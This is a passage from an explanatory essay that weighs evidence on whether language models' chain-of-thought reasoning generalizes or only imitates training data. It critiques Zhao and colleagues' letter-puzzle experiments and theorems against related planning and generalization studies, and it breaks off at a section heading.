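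*Language and Thought* (2025) sets these worries aside by using a functional standard, under which domain-general reasoning consists of regularly making reasonably good inferences across many subjects, in a way that goes beyond memorization or something close to it. By this standard, GPT-4 already qualifies. The paper adds that even a model that repeats training text has to solve a hard inference problem in choosing which text to repeat. That argument is weak, since a good search engine also chooses text. The standard therefore depends on the requirement to go beyond memorization, which brings back the question of unfamiliar problems.

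### How people do

If true reasoning must be independent of content, people often don't meet that standard, because subject matter influences their logical judgements. Psychologists call this a content effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same new problems to language models and to people, with 625 participants in one round and 360 in another.

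One task was to judge whether an argument is valid. Many people accept the argument that if all students read and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept that if all students read and some readers are professors, then some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid and have the same form, but the first conclusion is more believable. In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, participants accepted about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In the new experiment, people and all five models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one.

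Another was the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and you must choose which two to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 3 could. Most people pick the 3, and even academic mathematicians have scored below 50% on this arbitrary version. The problem gets much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Lampinen and colleagues found that people overall did no better than chance, even when a second round offered a bonus for the right answer. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people and showed larger content effects.

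A model's sensitivity to content isn't enough to show that it doesn't reason, unless we also conclude that most people don't reason. Lampinen and colleagues suggest treating abstract reasoning as a matter of degree. They offer two explanations for the similarity between people and models, which may still reach their answers in different ways. The models may have learned from a mostly believable world that believable conclusions tend to be true, as people do. Or they may have copied human mistakes from human text, as a sceptic would expect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also provides little direct evidence about CoT, because the models chose among fixed answers without writing any steps.

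### Worked examples that make no sense

The best early evidence for something like Shao and Cheng's view came from experiments with faulty examples. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) took the eight worked examples from the original CoT prompt for word problems and rewrote the steps so they no longer made sense. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The rewritten steps subtract 42 − 32 = 10 to get how many more the sister had than Leah, add 10 + 35 = 45, and then subtract an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39.

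With a version of GPT-3, accuracy on 800 problems from GSM8K was 15.4% with examples that had no reasoning steps, 48.5% with valid steps and 39.5% with invalid ones. The invalid steps therefore kept about 73% of the gain. Accuracy fell further, to 23.1%, when Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps. It fell to 11.0%, lower than with no steps, when the steps in the examples had nothing to do with the question (answering the chocolate problem with a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair, using different numbers).

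*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found a similar pattern on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks. Valid worked examples did best on average, invalid ones did almost as well, and both beat examples that gave only answers.

The steps the model wrote itself were different from the ones in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that when it reached the right answer, it had almost always used valid steps. A model that simply imitated its examples would have produced more nonsense like the mysterious 6. The model took the format and the instruction to stay on topic from the prompt, but its logic came from somewhere else.

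Wang and colleagues think the model's reasoning ability came from pretraining, and their results for other models support this. Flan-PaLM, a Google model whose developers had trained it on worked solutions to such problems, scored 63.8% with valid examples, 64.4% with invalid ones and 64.5% with irrelevant ones. It had apparently stopped needing the examples. But if the task was to continue the pattern in the prompt, the model failed it, and Wang and colleagues worry that models may rely so heavily on prior knowledge that they ignore the information in the prompt.

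The experiment is good evidence about what worked examples contribute but weak evidence about what the model does after reading them. The ability it gained in pretraining could have been a general procedure or a large stock of templates. The experiment also didn't directly test faulty steps written by the model itself, which would feed into its own answer. Training a model on mismatched steps is a separate case, because it changes the model's parameters. The validity of the examples did matter somewhat, since the GPT-3 model lost nine points without it.

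### Approximate retrieval

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) develops the imitation view further by proposing a mechanism and a way to test it. Kambhampati argues that a language model reconstructs a plausible continuation word by word, mixing pieces of the many texts it has absorbed, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. This "approximate retrieval" can produce new combinations, but nothing guarantees that they are correct. It is hard to distinguish from reasoning by looking at answers, just as an interviewer can no longer learn much by asking why manhole covers are round, because too many candidates have already heard the answer.

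Kambhampati's group therefore tested whether GPT-4 could still solve planning problems when the names in them were changed. In Blocks World, the task is to move blocks one at a time from one set of stacks to another. GPT-4 solved about 30% of these problems. When the group renamed the actions and objects but left the structure of the problems intact, GPT-4's performance collapsed. Renaming doesn't affect conventional planning programs, but it should greatly affect a system that retrieves plans by their resemblance to familiar text, so Kambhampati expected this result.

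The hypothesis has since grown to cover reasoning models. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati now places them between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. The intermediate text works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, and the exact words matter little as long as they bring up something useful. On this view, models have improved so much at mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers, which gives developers an easy training signal. The models still have an "inference horizon", a limit to how many steps they can follow.

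Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state the idea about the intermediate text more formally, while calling it speculative. For a task T there may be some extra text PA that makes the model more likely to solve it:

P(model solves T given T + PA) > P(model solves T given T alone).

Training would then teach the model to write such text itself. The inequality doesn't require the text to make sense to a reader, and when it does, that may be because the model has picked up cultural routines from human writing. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of "aha", which marks a sudden change of mind when a person says it but adds one token to the input when the model writes it. They accept that the text can sometimes read as reasoning, but claim that users can't rely on it.

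However, the inequality also holds for useful working. "Carry 1" is extra text too, and it makes a correct answer more likely because of what it means. The disagreement is over whether the content of the steps matters, and only experiments that alter the steps can settle it. The inference horizon has a similar weakness as evidence. A system that follows a correct procedure but makes an error once in every thousand steps on average would also have a horizon, because it would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

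Changing the names is a better test, and newer models have largely passed it. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) took eight domains and generated 360 new planning problems, some with hundreds of blocks. They checked every plan with a validation program. They then replaced all the names in the problems with random strings. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

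| System | Normal names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 behaved as approximate retrieval predicts. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 40% of its successes and GPT-5 about a quarter, so names still helped both models considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6%, although it wrote much longer chains of thought to make up for the missing names.

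Gemini recognised the problems by their structure in four of the eight domains, which a defender of retrieval could use to explain its results. For example, it identified a disguised version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, in its written steps. But Corrêa and colleagues found no sign of recognition in the other four domains, and the losses there were no worse. The number of problems Gemini solved fell from 141 to 134 in the domains it didn't identify and from 104 to 97 in those it did.

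Names still matter for some models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) disguised 40 Blocks World problems in stages and gave them to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model from Alibaba. The model solved 27 with normal names and 16 with every name replaced, even though the shortest solutions were the same length. The sample is small, the model is weaker, and the prompt allowed only the list of actions, so Qwen couldn't write out its steps as Gemini did.

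Kambhampati himself distinguishes between knowing facts and recipes about planning and assembling them into a plan that works, and he calls the second reasoning. By that distinction, a valid plan of several hundred steps for a new problem counts against pure retrieval, even if the strongest models retrieve their methods. In Blocks World, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and built the required stacks from there. It could easily have found this strategy in its training data, but it had to apply the strategy to a new arrangement and keep track of where every block was.

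The imitation hypothesis would be less plausible if a model's accuracy held steady as problems became less like its training data, in structure as well as in names, and more plausible if accuracy fell steadily. Testing this requires knowing what the model trained on. If any success can count as retrieval of something similar, and nobody can say what the training data contained, then no result from a commercial model could refute the hypothesis.

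## What did Zhao and colleagues find when they changed task, length and format?

Zhao and colleagues trained models only on letter puzzles they had invented, which gave them exact control over the training data. The models solved every puzzle of the kinds they had trained on and almost none of any other kind. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, because in several of the tests the training data didn't determine the right answer.

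Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University call their hypothesis the data distribution lens. On this view, a model that writes a chain of thought produces something close to the chains it saw in training. The hypothesis also holds that how well this works depends on how far the test questions differ from the training questions, not on the model's architecture or size. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published a revised version in July 2026 that covers hundreds of models with up to 14 billion parameters.

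### A world made of letters

The test environment, DataAlchemy, has only the 26 letters as symbols, and its puzzles use strings of two to six letters. A typical string has four, so there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible strings of that length.

There are two main operations. Rotation, written f₁, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. It turns APPLE into NCCYR. Shift, written f₂, moves the first letter to the end and turns APPLE into PPLEA. A standard puzzle applies two operations in a row, which can happen in four ways:

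| Operations | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, rotate | NCCYR | APPLE |
| Rotate, shift | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Shift, rotate | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| Shift, shift | PPLEA | PLEAP |

Rotating twice gives back APPLE because 13 + 13 = 26. Rotation and shift give the same result in either order, because rotation changes the letters and shift only moves them.

Each training text contains a string and the labels of two operations, then the chain of thought, then the answer. The chain of thought gives the string after the first operation and the label of the remaining operation. For APPL with a rotation and then a shift, the chain is NCCY and the label for a shift, and the answer is CCYN. The labels are arbitrary, so a model can learn what they mean only from examples. The data also don't give the order of the alphabet, so for the model a rotation is 26 separate letter replacements.

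The smallest GPT-style model has the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but with only 4 layers and 32 numbers to represent each token. It has about 68,000 parameters, compared with PaLM's 540 billion. Training started from random parameters and went through the data ten times. Every puzzle has one correct chain, so a program could check each output. The main score was exact match, the share of outputs that matched the correct one token for token.

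### New combinations and new operations

Zhao and colleagues first changed the operations while keeping the strings and their length the same. The table also gives two scores that account for partial matches. Edit distance is the share of a text that would have to change to make it correct. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short sequences of tokens two texts share, with 1 for identical texts.

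| Test puzzles | Example | Exact match | Edit distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | Train and test on rotate, rotate | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| New combination of familiar operations | Train on the other three, test on shift, shift | 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| One familiar and one new operation | Train on rotate, rotate; test on rotate, shift | 0% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Only new operations | Train on rotate, rotate; test on shift, shift | 0% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

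The perfect score in the first row is impressive for such a small network. It has too few parameters to store hundreds of thousands of answers separately, so it must have learned how the operations treat letters and positions. Outside the trained combinations, exact match immediately fell to almost zero, while the partial-credit scores got steadily worse as the puzzles became less familiar. Zhao and colleagues take this steady decline as direct support for their hypothesis.

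They then scored the chain of thought and the answer separately:

| Training | Test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All combinations except rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Only rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Only shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues found cases of correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and of wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer. They interpret both as signs that the model matches patterns and that its stated reasoning is unfaithful. But a puzzle with two operations has only one intermediate result, and the second operation produces the answer. "Correct steps, wrong answer" therefore means that the model carried out the first operation correctly and the second incorrectly.

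The opposite mismatch, a correct answer after incorrect steps, can occur because the operations commute. A model trained only to rotate and then shift does the same when the labels come in the other order, and it still gets the right answer. Ignoring the instructions is a real fault, but the model's chain does lead to its answer, so the mismatch doesn't show that the chain misdescribes how the model got there.

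Results with a third operation, f₃, confirm that the right answers depended on the operations commuting. f₃ reverses a string, turning APPL into LPPA, and it matters whether the reversal comes before or after a shift. Models trained on only one order of shift and reversal got no steps or answers right on the other order. A model trained on every combination except two reversals in a row got the first step right every time, but the answer right only 9.19% of the time. When two shifts in a row were left out instead, even the first step was right only 6.66% of the time.

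The model did as badly on unfamiliar strings as on unfamiliar operations. Exact match fell to zero when the test strings put familiar letters in new orders (for example, BCDA after training on ABCD) or contained new letters. In one case, training strings used only A to M and test strings only N to Z. The model had to shift NNNQ and then rotate the result. The correct outputs were NNQN and then AADA, but the model wrote AACE and then NNPR.

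Part of that puzzle was unfair because, unless some training example included a string rotated twice, no example showed which letter replaces N. But the model also failed at the shift, which didn't require that information because moving the first letter to the end works the same way for any letters.

### Two rules that fit the same data

When Zhao and colleagues left "shift, shift" out of the training data, every training puzzle that began with a shift ended with a rotation. At least two rules then fit all the training examples. One is to carry out the two operations the labels name. The other is to do the same, except that an initial shift is always followed by a rotation. The two rules give different answers only for the puzzles missing from training. For APPL with two shifts, the first gives PLAP and the second gives CCYN.

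Zhao and colleagues traced the few correct answers to strings like ANAN, for which the right and wrong operations happen to give the same result. Shifting ANAN gives NANA, and both a second shift and a rotation turn NANA back into ANAN. This works only for strings that alternate between a letter and its partner 13 places away. There are 26 of them among the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the table. A model that always rotated after an initial shift would get this score, so the correct answers don't show that the model learned the second rule.

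When the puzzle changed, the model appears to have consistently applied a rule that nothing in its training contradicted. The same problem arises when "rotate, rotate" is missing from training, because then a shift follows every initial rotation.

The failure still shows a weakness in compositional generalization, the ability to solve new combinations of steps learned in other combinations. The first rule is simpler, and the rest of the training data required the model to use the second label, because an initial rotation could come before either operation. A person would probably assume that a label means the same thing wherever it appears, but the network had no such bias, or one too weak to affect the outcome. However, two operations give only four combinations, and three examples of how labels combine are very little evidence for a general rule. The experiment can't show what a model would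 learn from a hundred operations and most of their combinations.

The tests with entirely new operations are even weaker evidence. If a model has seen only rotations, the label for a shift is meaningless to it. The label could stand for a reversal, a rotation by five places or anything else, so even the most careful reasoner could only guess. A score of 0% therefore doesn't show whether the model reasons or imitates, because it would fail either way.

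Zhao and colleagues give a slightly different example of failure for the partly new condition. The model had trained only on "rotate, shift" and was asked to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first rotation, but then wrote the label for a shift instead of a second rotation and answered HFCU. The model had seen both operations in training, but because every training question had the same two labels in the same order, it could ignore them and still get a perfect score.

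### Length and noise

In the length experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained models only on four-letter strings and then tested them on strings of two to six letters. Exact match was 100% at four letters and 0% at every other length. Scores that give partial credit were somewhat better for lengths near four. BLEU for the full chain was 0.55 at three letters and 0.62 at five, compared with 0.42 at two and 0.48 at six.

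In one failure, the model had to rotate IGLLQ and then shift it, which gives VTYYD and then TYYDV. It wrote TYY and then answered TYYV. This is the correct answer without the D, which cuts it to four letters, the length of every training answer.

The training data were ambiguous here as well. When every string has four letters, "move the first letter to the end" and "move the first letter to fourth place" are the same instruction. Only strings of other lengths could show which one is meant. Zhao and colleagues found evidence for this when they changed how they prepared the data. Joining texts and cutting them into segments helped the model handle new lengths, which they attribute to it having seen a range of effective lengths, while padding texts with blank tokens to a fixed length didn't help.

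Changing the number of operations had a similar effect. Models trained on puzzles with a single number of operations did well on puzzles with that number and failed on others. When the training data mixed different numbers of operations and its total size stayed the same, a larger share of one-step puzzles improved performance on one-step puzzles but worsened it on two-step puzzles. In one example, a model trained on double rotations had to rotate AABD once, which gives NNOQ. It wrote an eight-letter string ending in NNOQ, the correct result, but then continued as in its training examples and answered AABD, which is what a second rotation produces.

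In the third set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues added noise to familiar questions by inserting a meaningless token, deleting a token, replacing one with a meaningless token, or mixing all three. Accuracy fell steadily as they raised the noise level from 5% to 30%. Insertions usually lowered accuracy the most. Noise in the strings or operation labels lowered it much more than noise elsewhere in the question.

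Many of these format changes alter the problem itself, unlike rewording a question. Deleting a letter from APPL leaves a three-letter string, so the test of format becomes a test of length. Replacing a letter with noise removes information that the answer depends on. Deleting an operation label turns a two-step puzzle into a one-step one, and Zhao and colleagues describe one such failure as a mishandling of format and length together. A better test of format would keep the problem the same and change how it looks, for example by putting the labels before the string. Noise in the less important tokens had little effect, which suggests that the models were not equally sensitive to every surface change.

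### A repair with very few examples

Zhao and colleagues then tried to fix these failures with supervised fine-tuning, adding a small share of the unfamiliar puzzles to the training. A share of 0.00015 was generally enough for the model to learn new combinations of operations quickly. If that is a share of all possible four-letter strings, it is about 70 examples.

Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch because it slightly enlarges the set of familiar problems without giving the model any general ability. Fixing one combination may not fix the next, but 70 examples can't contain the answers for more than 450,000 strings, so the model must have generalized from a few strings to the rest. The small number of examples also fits the explanation that two rules competed, because a model that can already apply a shift as either the first or the second step only needs evidence that one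 shift can follow another.

The same method worked less well for unfamiliar strings. Zhao and colleagues varied how many changes separated the test strings from the strings used for fine-tuning. Accuracy recovered quickly when the two sets were close, but stayed at its lowest level when they were three changes apart. This result supports their view better than the quick repair of operations does, since the model apparently learned to handle strings close to those in its training rather than a rule that works for any letters. Answer accuracy and step accuracy also rose at different times during this training, so the model sometimes got the answer right before it could write the step that should lead to it.

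### What the two theorems prove

Zhao and colleagues also offer mathematical support for their hypothesis. Their generalization bound limits how much worse a model can do on a test than in training. Let each output receive a penalty between 0 and B. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

test error ≤ training error + 2B × TV + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where each error is an average penalty. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of examples. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

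If the penalty is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, then B = 1. When TV is 0.1, the second term allows at most another 20 percentage points of error. When TV is 0.5 or more, the bound allows an error of at least 100%, which is already the maximum possible.

The bound is useless for any combination of operations missing from training. For example, questions that require two shifts have probability 0 in training and probability 1 in the test, so TV is 1 and the bound is at least 2. A model could get every question wrong or every question right and still satisfy it. A program that had learned to add by carrying on three-digit sums would be just as far from its training distribution on fifty-digit sums, yet it would make no errors. The bound therefore allows failure under a large distribution shift but doesn't predict it. It also doesn't depend on whether the model writes a chain of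 thought.

The last term of the formula has a separate problem. The proof assumes the model is fixed before the training examples are drawn, but training fits the model's parameters to those examples. A standard proof would need an extra term for how flexible the model is.

The failure-threshold theorem comes closer to what Zhao and colleagues want to show. It starts from a score for how unfamiliar a puzzle is:

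T = α × (letters new to their position) + β × (new operations) + γ × (1 if the combination is new, otherwise 0)

The weights α, β and γ are positive. Under the theorem, for some positive constants κ and τ, the chance of a fully correct chain is at most exp(−κ(T − τ)) whenever T exceeds the threshold τ. Success would then decline exponentially as puzzles become less familiar.

The proof assumes most of this. It takes the model's chance of success on familiar puzzles, π₀, and multiplies it by a factor below one for each new letter, each new operation and a new combination. If π₀ is 1 and each new letter halves the chance, four new letters leave a chance of 1/2⁴, or about 6%. Repeated multiplication by such factors produces an exponential decline for any model. But the proof can't show whether the factors are below one, and for the program that carries, the factor for a new pair of digits in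 a column is exactly one.

The proof doesn't establish a threshold either. The theorem requires a positive τ, but the proof sets τ to ln π₀ / κ, which is zero or negative because π₀ is a probability. Choosing a positive τ would keep the inequality true but weaken it. Under the proof's assumptions, the chance of success starts to fall with the first unfamiliar element.

Zhao and colleagues propose that error varies with length along an upside-down bell curve, lowest at the training length and rising towards 1 on both sides. They fit the curve's width to the data and present its shape as a modelling assumption based on their results, not a rigorous proof. The curve can describe scores that give partial credit, but exact match drops from 100% to zero in a single step, which leaves little to fit a curve to.

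The novelty score also doesn't predict how often the final answers are right. In one test, the model had to apply two shifts after training on the other three combinations of shift and rotate. In another, it had to apply "shift, rotate" after training only on "rotate, shift". Both tests use familiar operations in one new combination, so both score γ, but the model answered 0.01% of the first puzzles correctly and 100% of the second. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns complete chains. The difference in accuracy came from whether the wrong rule happened to produce the right output. Predicting that requires knowing which rule the model learned as well as how unfamiliar the puzzle is.

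### The missing comparison

Measuring how much a chain of thought helps, or how fragile its benefit is, requires comparing models that write steps with models that don't. Zhao and colleagues report no two-step models trained on answers alone in the main experiments or the appendices, so we don't know how such a model would do on the new combinations.

If a model that didn't write steps failed in the same way, the failures would reflect what transformers learn from narrow data, with or without a chain of thought. If it did better, the written steps would be harmful outside the training distribution. If it did worse on some of the more lenient scores, the steps would help slightly even there. Without this comparison, the experiments show only that models that write steps fail, which isn't enough to establish that CoT reasoning in particular is a mirage.

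The puzzles are also poorly suited to showing a benefit from written steps. The theoretical case for chain of thought concerns problems that need more sequential operations than a model has layers, and applying two operations to four letters takes very little computation. "Rotate, shift" can even be done as a single operation that moves each letter one place and changes it at the same time. A four-layer network could learn to do this without reading its intermediate string, which may be why answers and steps improved at different times during fine-tuning. DataAlchemy can generate much longer sequences of operations, for which writing down intermediate results should matter more, but the reported tests use at most three.

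### From small models to large ones

In the August 2025 blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke objects that the model is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. Goedecke estimates that it has about 600,000 parameters, more than the smallest models in the study. The post argues that the idea of a reasoning model is obvious, and that developers didn't build one until 2024 because earlier models weren't capable enough. Even GPT-3.5, on this view, would have been too weak to keep track of several possible solutions at once. Goedecke therefore doubts that the findings apply to models with one billion, ten billion or a hundred billion parameters.

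The 2026 version partly answers this. Zhao and colleagues trained models of two designs, GPT and Meta's LLaMA, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The larger models did better on familiar and nearly familiar puzzles and needed fewer fine-tuning examples to learn new ones. But they failed in the same way once the puzzles were different enough. Varying the randomness of token choice within a reasonable range didn't change the pattern.

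They also fine-tuned two large models already trained on ordinary language, LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Both reached 100% on familiar combinations. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B 0.01%, and both scored zero when an operation was new. After training on two-step puzzles, both scored 0% on one-step puzzles. On three-step puzzles, LLaMA3-8B scored 0% and Qwen3-14B 0.26%. With 5% noise, exact match fell to 32.3% for LLaMA3-8B and 10.0% for Qwen3-14B, and with 30% noise both were close to zero.

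These results weaken the objection about size, but they don't show how a large model reasons when given an unfamiliar problem in the usual way. Before fine-tuning, both models answered the puzzles at random because the labels meant nothing to them. Fine-tuning then made 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, about 3 million in all, from the same narrow set of puzzles. This training strongly favours any rule that fits the examples, including one that always follows a shift with a rotation. Zhao and colleagues didn't describe the operations to the models in words, as a user normally would when explaining a new task. A model that fails after this fine-tuning might still succeed if told what each label means and allowed to write out the steps.

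Goedecke's second objection is that the puzzles require computation but no choices. Turning ABCD into BCDE means following a fixed procedure, whereas reasoning involves considering several approaches and abandoning those that don't work. Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait, what if we tried" in their chains, and adding "Wait" to a chain makes a model think for longer. A model trained on DataAlchemy has never seen a chain that changes direction, so it can't correct itself in this way. For the same reason, Goedecke argues that simulated reasoning has to take place in human language.

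The experiments do leave this out, since the small models have no opportunity to notice that an answer has the wrong number of letters and try again. But it would be odd to exclude fixed procedures from reasoning, since solving a hard mathematics problem involves a lot of routine calculation. If a model couldn't apply two familiar operations in a new combination, its ability to choose between approaches wouldn't be much use. The objection limits how far the results extend, but they are still relevant. Goedecke also complains that the paper neither defines real reasoning nor compares the models with people, who make many of the same errors.

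Zhao and colleagues argue that the findings extend to large models because the same errors appeared at every size and in both designs. The models fell back on the nearest familiar combination and kept to the length of their training examples, and noise in important places easily disrupted them. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against treating fluent steps as a sign of reliability in medicine, finance or law, and advise developers to test systems on problems unlike the training data. This advice is sensible even if the models do reason. They also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can measure how much a test question differs from a commercial model's training data, and that brittleness in natural language may be subtler and depend more on the task.

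The argument from size has a basic weakness because all these models learned the puzzles from almost equally narrow data. Training on three combinations of two operations gives a network with 3 billion parameters the same evidence for one rule over another as it gives a network with 68,000. Ordinary large models differ from the small ones in the variety of their training as well as in size. When Zhao and colleagues let the effective length of the training texts vary, the models handled new lengths better, which suggests that variety matters. Later controlled studies have varied the training data much more.

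## Under what training do learned steps carry over to new problems?

Learned steps carry over when a new problem is made of steps the model has already learned and each written step contains the information required for the next. The training data must also be varied enough that the model can't fit it with a shortcut. In several controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 that met these conditions, models solved problems longer than any in their training or that combined the steps in new ways. Zhao and colleagues' models failed similar tests after much narrower training.

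### How errors add up

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) treats a chain of thought as a small procedure that the model applies repeatedly. Each atomic step takes the current state, which is all the text the model needs at that point, and produces the next piece of text. In the paper's theory, training contains single steps but no complete chains for the target task, and no questions paired with final answers. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German could translate English into German by way of French, even if it had never seen English paired with German.

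Their main theorem limits the error on the whole task by the errors on its steps:

final error ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Here T is the number of steps, and rᵢ is the model's average loss on step i when everything before it is correct. (Loss is a penalty for giving the correct text a low probability.) B is the largest possible loss, and k is the number of tokens per step. The proof uses the fact that a wrong answer needs a first wrong step. Up to that step, the model was working from correct text, which is the situation rᵢ measures. The factor in front appears because the theorem is stated in terms of losses instead of mistakes, and it doesn't grow with the number of steps. In plain error rates, ten steps that each go wrong 1% of the time give a wrong answer at most 10% of the time.

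If the steps in the new task differ from those in training, the bound needs an extra term, d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T, inside the brackets. Each dᵢ is the largest gap that any model of the same design could have between its loss on step i in the new task and its loss on that step in training. Putting familiar steps in a new order adds nothing to this bound, though it made Zhao and colleagues' bound useless. But because dᵢ is calculated for the worst possible model, it can be large even when the trained model has learned a rule that works everywhere. Like Zhao and colleagues' bound, this one allows for failure on unfamiliar steps but does not predict it.

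Even small error rates matter in long chains. If each step is right with probability p, regardless of the others, then all T steps are right with probability pᵀ:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that has learned the right rule but sometimes slips should lose accuracy gradually as problems get longer, while one that never learned the rule should fail even on short problems that require it, often making the same mistake every time. Zhao and colleagues' models evidently hadn't learned the general rule, because they failed on puzzles no longer than the ones they solved, and a steady rate of slips couldn't produce that pattern.

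Some mistakes also do more damage than others. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, consider a model that can only multiply single digits, multiply by ten and add. To find 7 × 26, it can work out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The chain replaces an unfamiliar question with familiar ones, but a mistake changes the questions that follow. If the model writes 15 for the first product, it will go on to 150 and then 192, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 10 even though every later step is right.

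How far an error grows depends on how strongly each answer changes when its question changes (φ), and how strongly each new question changes when the earlier text changes (δ). Let r = φδ. In the simplest case, the worst-case error after K steps is proportional to

(1 − rᴷ⁻¹) / (1 − r)

or to K − 1 when r is exactly 1. For eleven steps this factor is about 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 1, and 1,023 if r is 2. Zhang and colleagues also prove that without limits on this sensitivity, a model that is almost exactly right on every single question can still end up as wrong as possible.

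Both theories assume that the problem has already been broken into steps. They explain how a model could carry out a known procedure on a new problem, but not how it would find the procedure.

### From short chains to long ones

Liang and colleagues tested their theory on Atom-Task, a set of puzzles much like Zhao and colleagues'. The strings are built from six Greek letters, and the five operations are reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling every letter, removing repeated neighbours, and moving the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 5,000 steps in total, grouped into puzzles of different lengths. For each step, the model wrote the operation, the string before and after it, and the operations still to come. The table gives the share of new puzzles it solved.

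| Training puzzles | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three steps, answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

With written steps, accuracy declines gradually as puzzles require more steps, as expected of a model that has learned the rule but makes occasional errors. However, the error rate per step also rises. The model solved 99.3% of three-step puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per step. At that rate it would have solved 98% of nine-step puzzles, but it solved 79%, or about 97.4% per step. One likely reason is that repeated doubling makes the strings longer than any in training, so the steps become less like those the model was trained on. The extra term in the bound covers this kind of shift.

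In another experiment, one operation appeared only in one-step puzzles during training. Accuracy on nine-step puzzles still ranged from 66.7% when that operation was doubling to 87.1% when it was reversal. If the operations in the test puzzles were chosen at random, about 87% of the puzzles included that operation, so a model that couldn't use it in a chain would have solved only about 13%.

By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Qwen3-14B on two-step puzzles, it solved 0.26% of three-step ones. The written format can't explain the difference in results, because both sets of models wrote out the intermediate string and the remaining operations. But Liang and colleagues used five operations instead of two or three, so their puzzles contained many more combinations. They also trained on 1,666 three-step puzzles instead of about 3 million examples, and put a worked example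 in the prompt. Without that example, accuracy on seven-step puzzles fell from 88.9% to 82.5%. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

The amount of training data also affected how often the model made mistakes. When trained on a tenth of the three-step puzzles, about 167, it still solved 91.9% of new three-step puzzles but only 58.7% of seven-step ones. Corrupting 20% of the steps in the training data did no visible harm.

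Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of solved maths problems, and tested them on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 64.4% to 79.2% after training on written solutions but fell to 19.4% after training on answers alone. Llama2-7B, an older model from Meta, rose from 2.5% to 39.1% with solutions and to 8.2% with answers alone. Scores changed little when the training problems were chosen to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. Qwen scored 78.6% to 79.5% and Llama scored 36.6% to 38.7%. This is much weaker evidence than Atom-Task because Qwen could already solve most of the problems and, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, MetaMathQA and GSM8K belong to the same family.

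### Using a known fact in a new place

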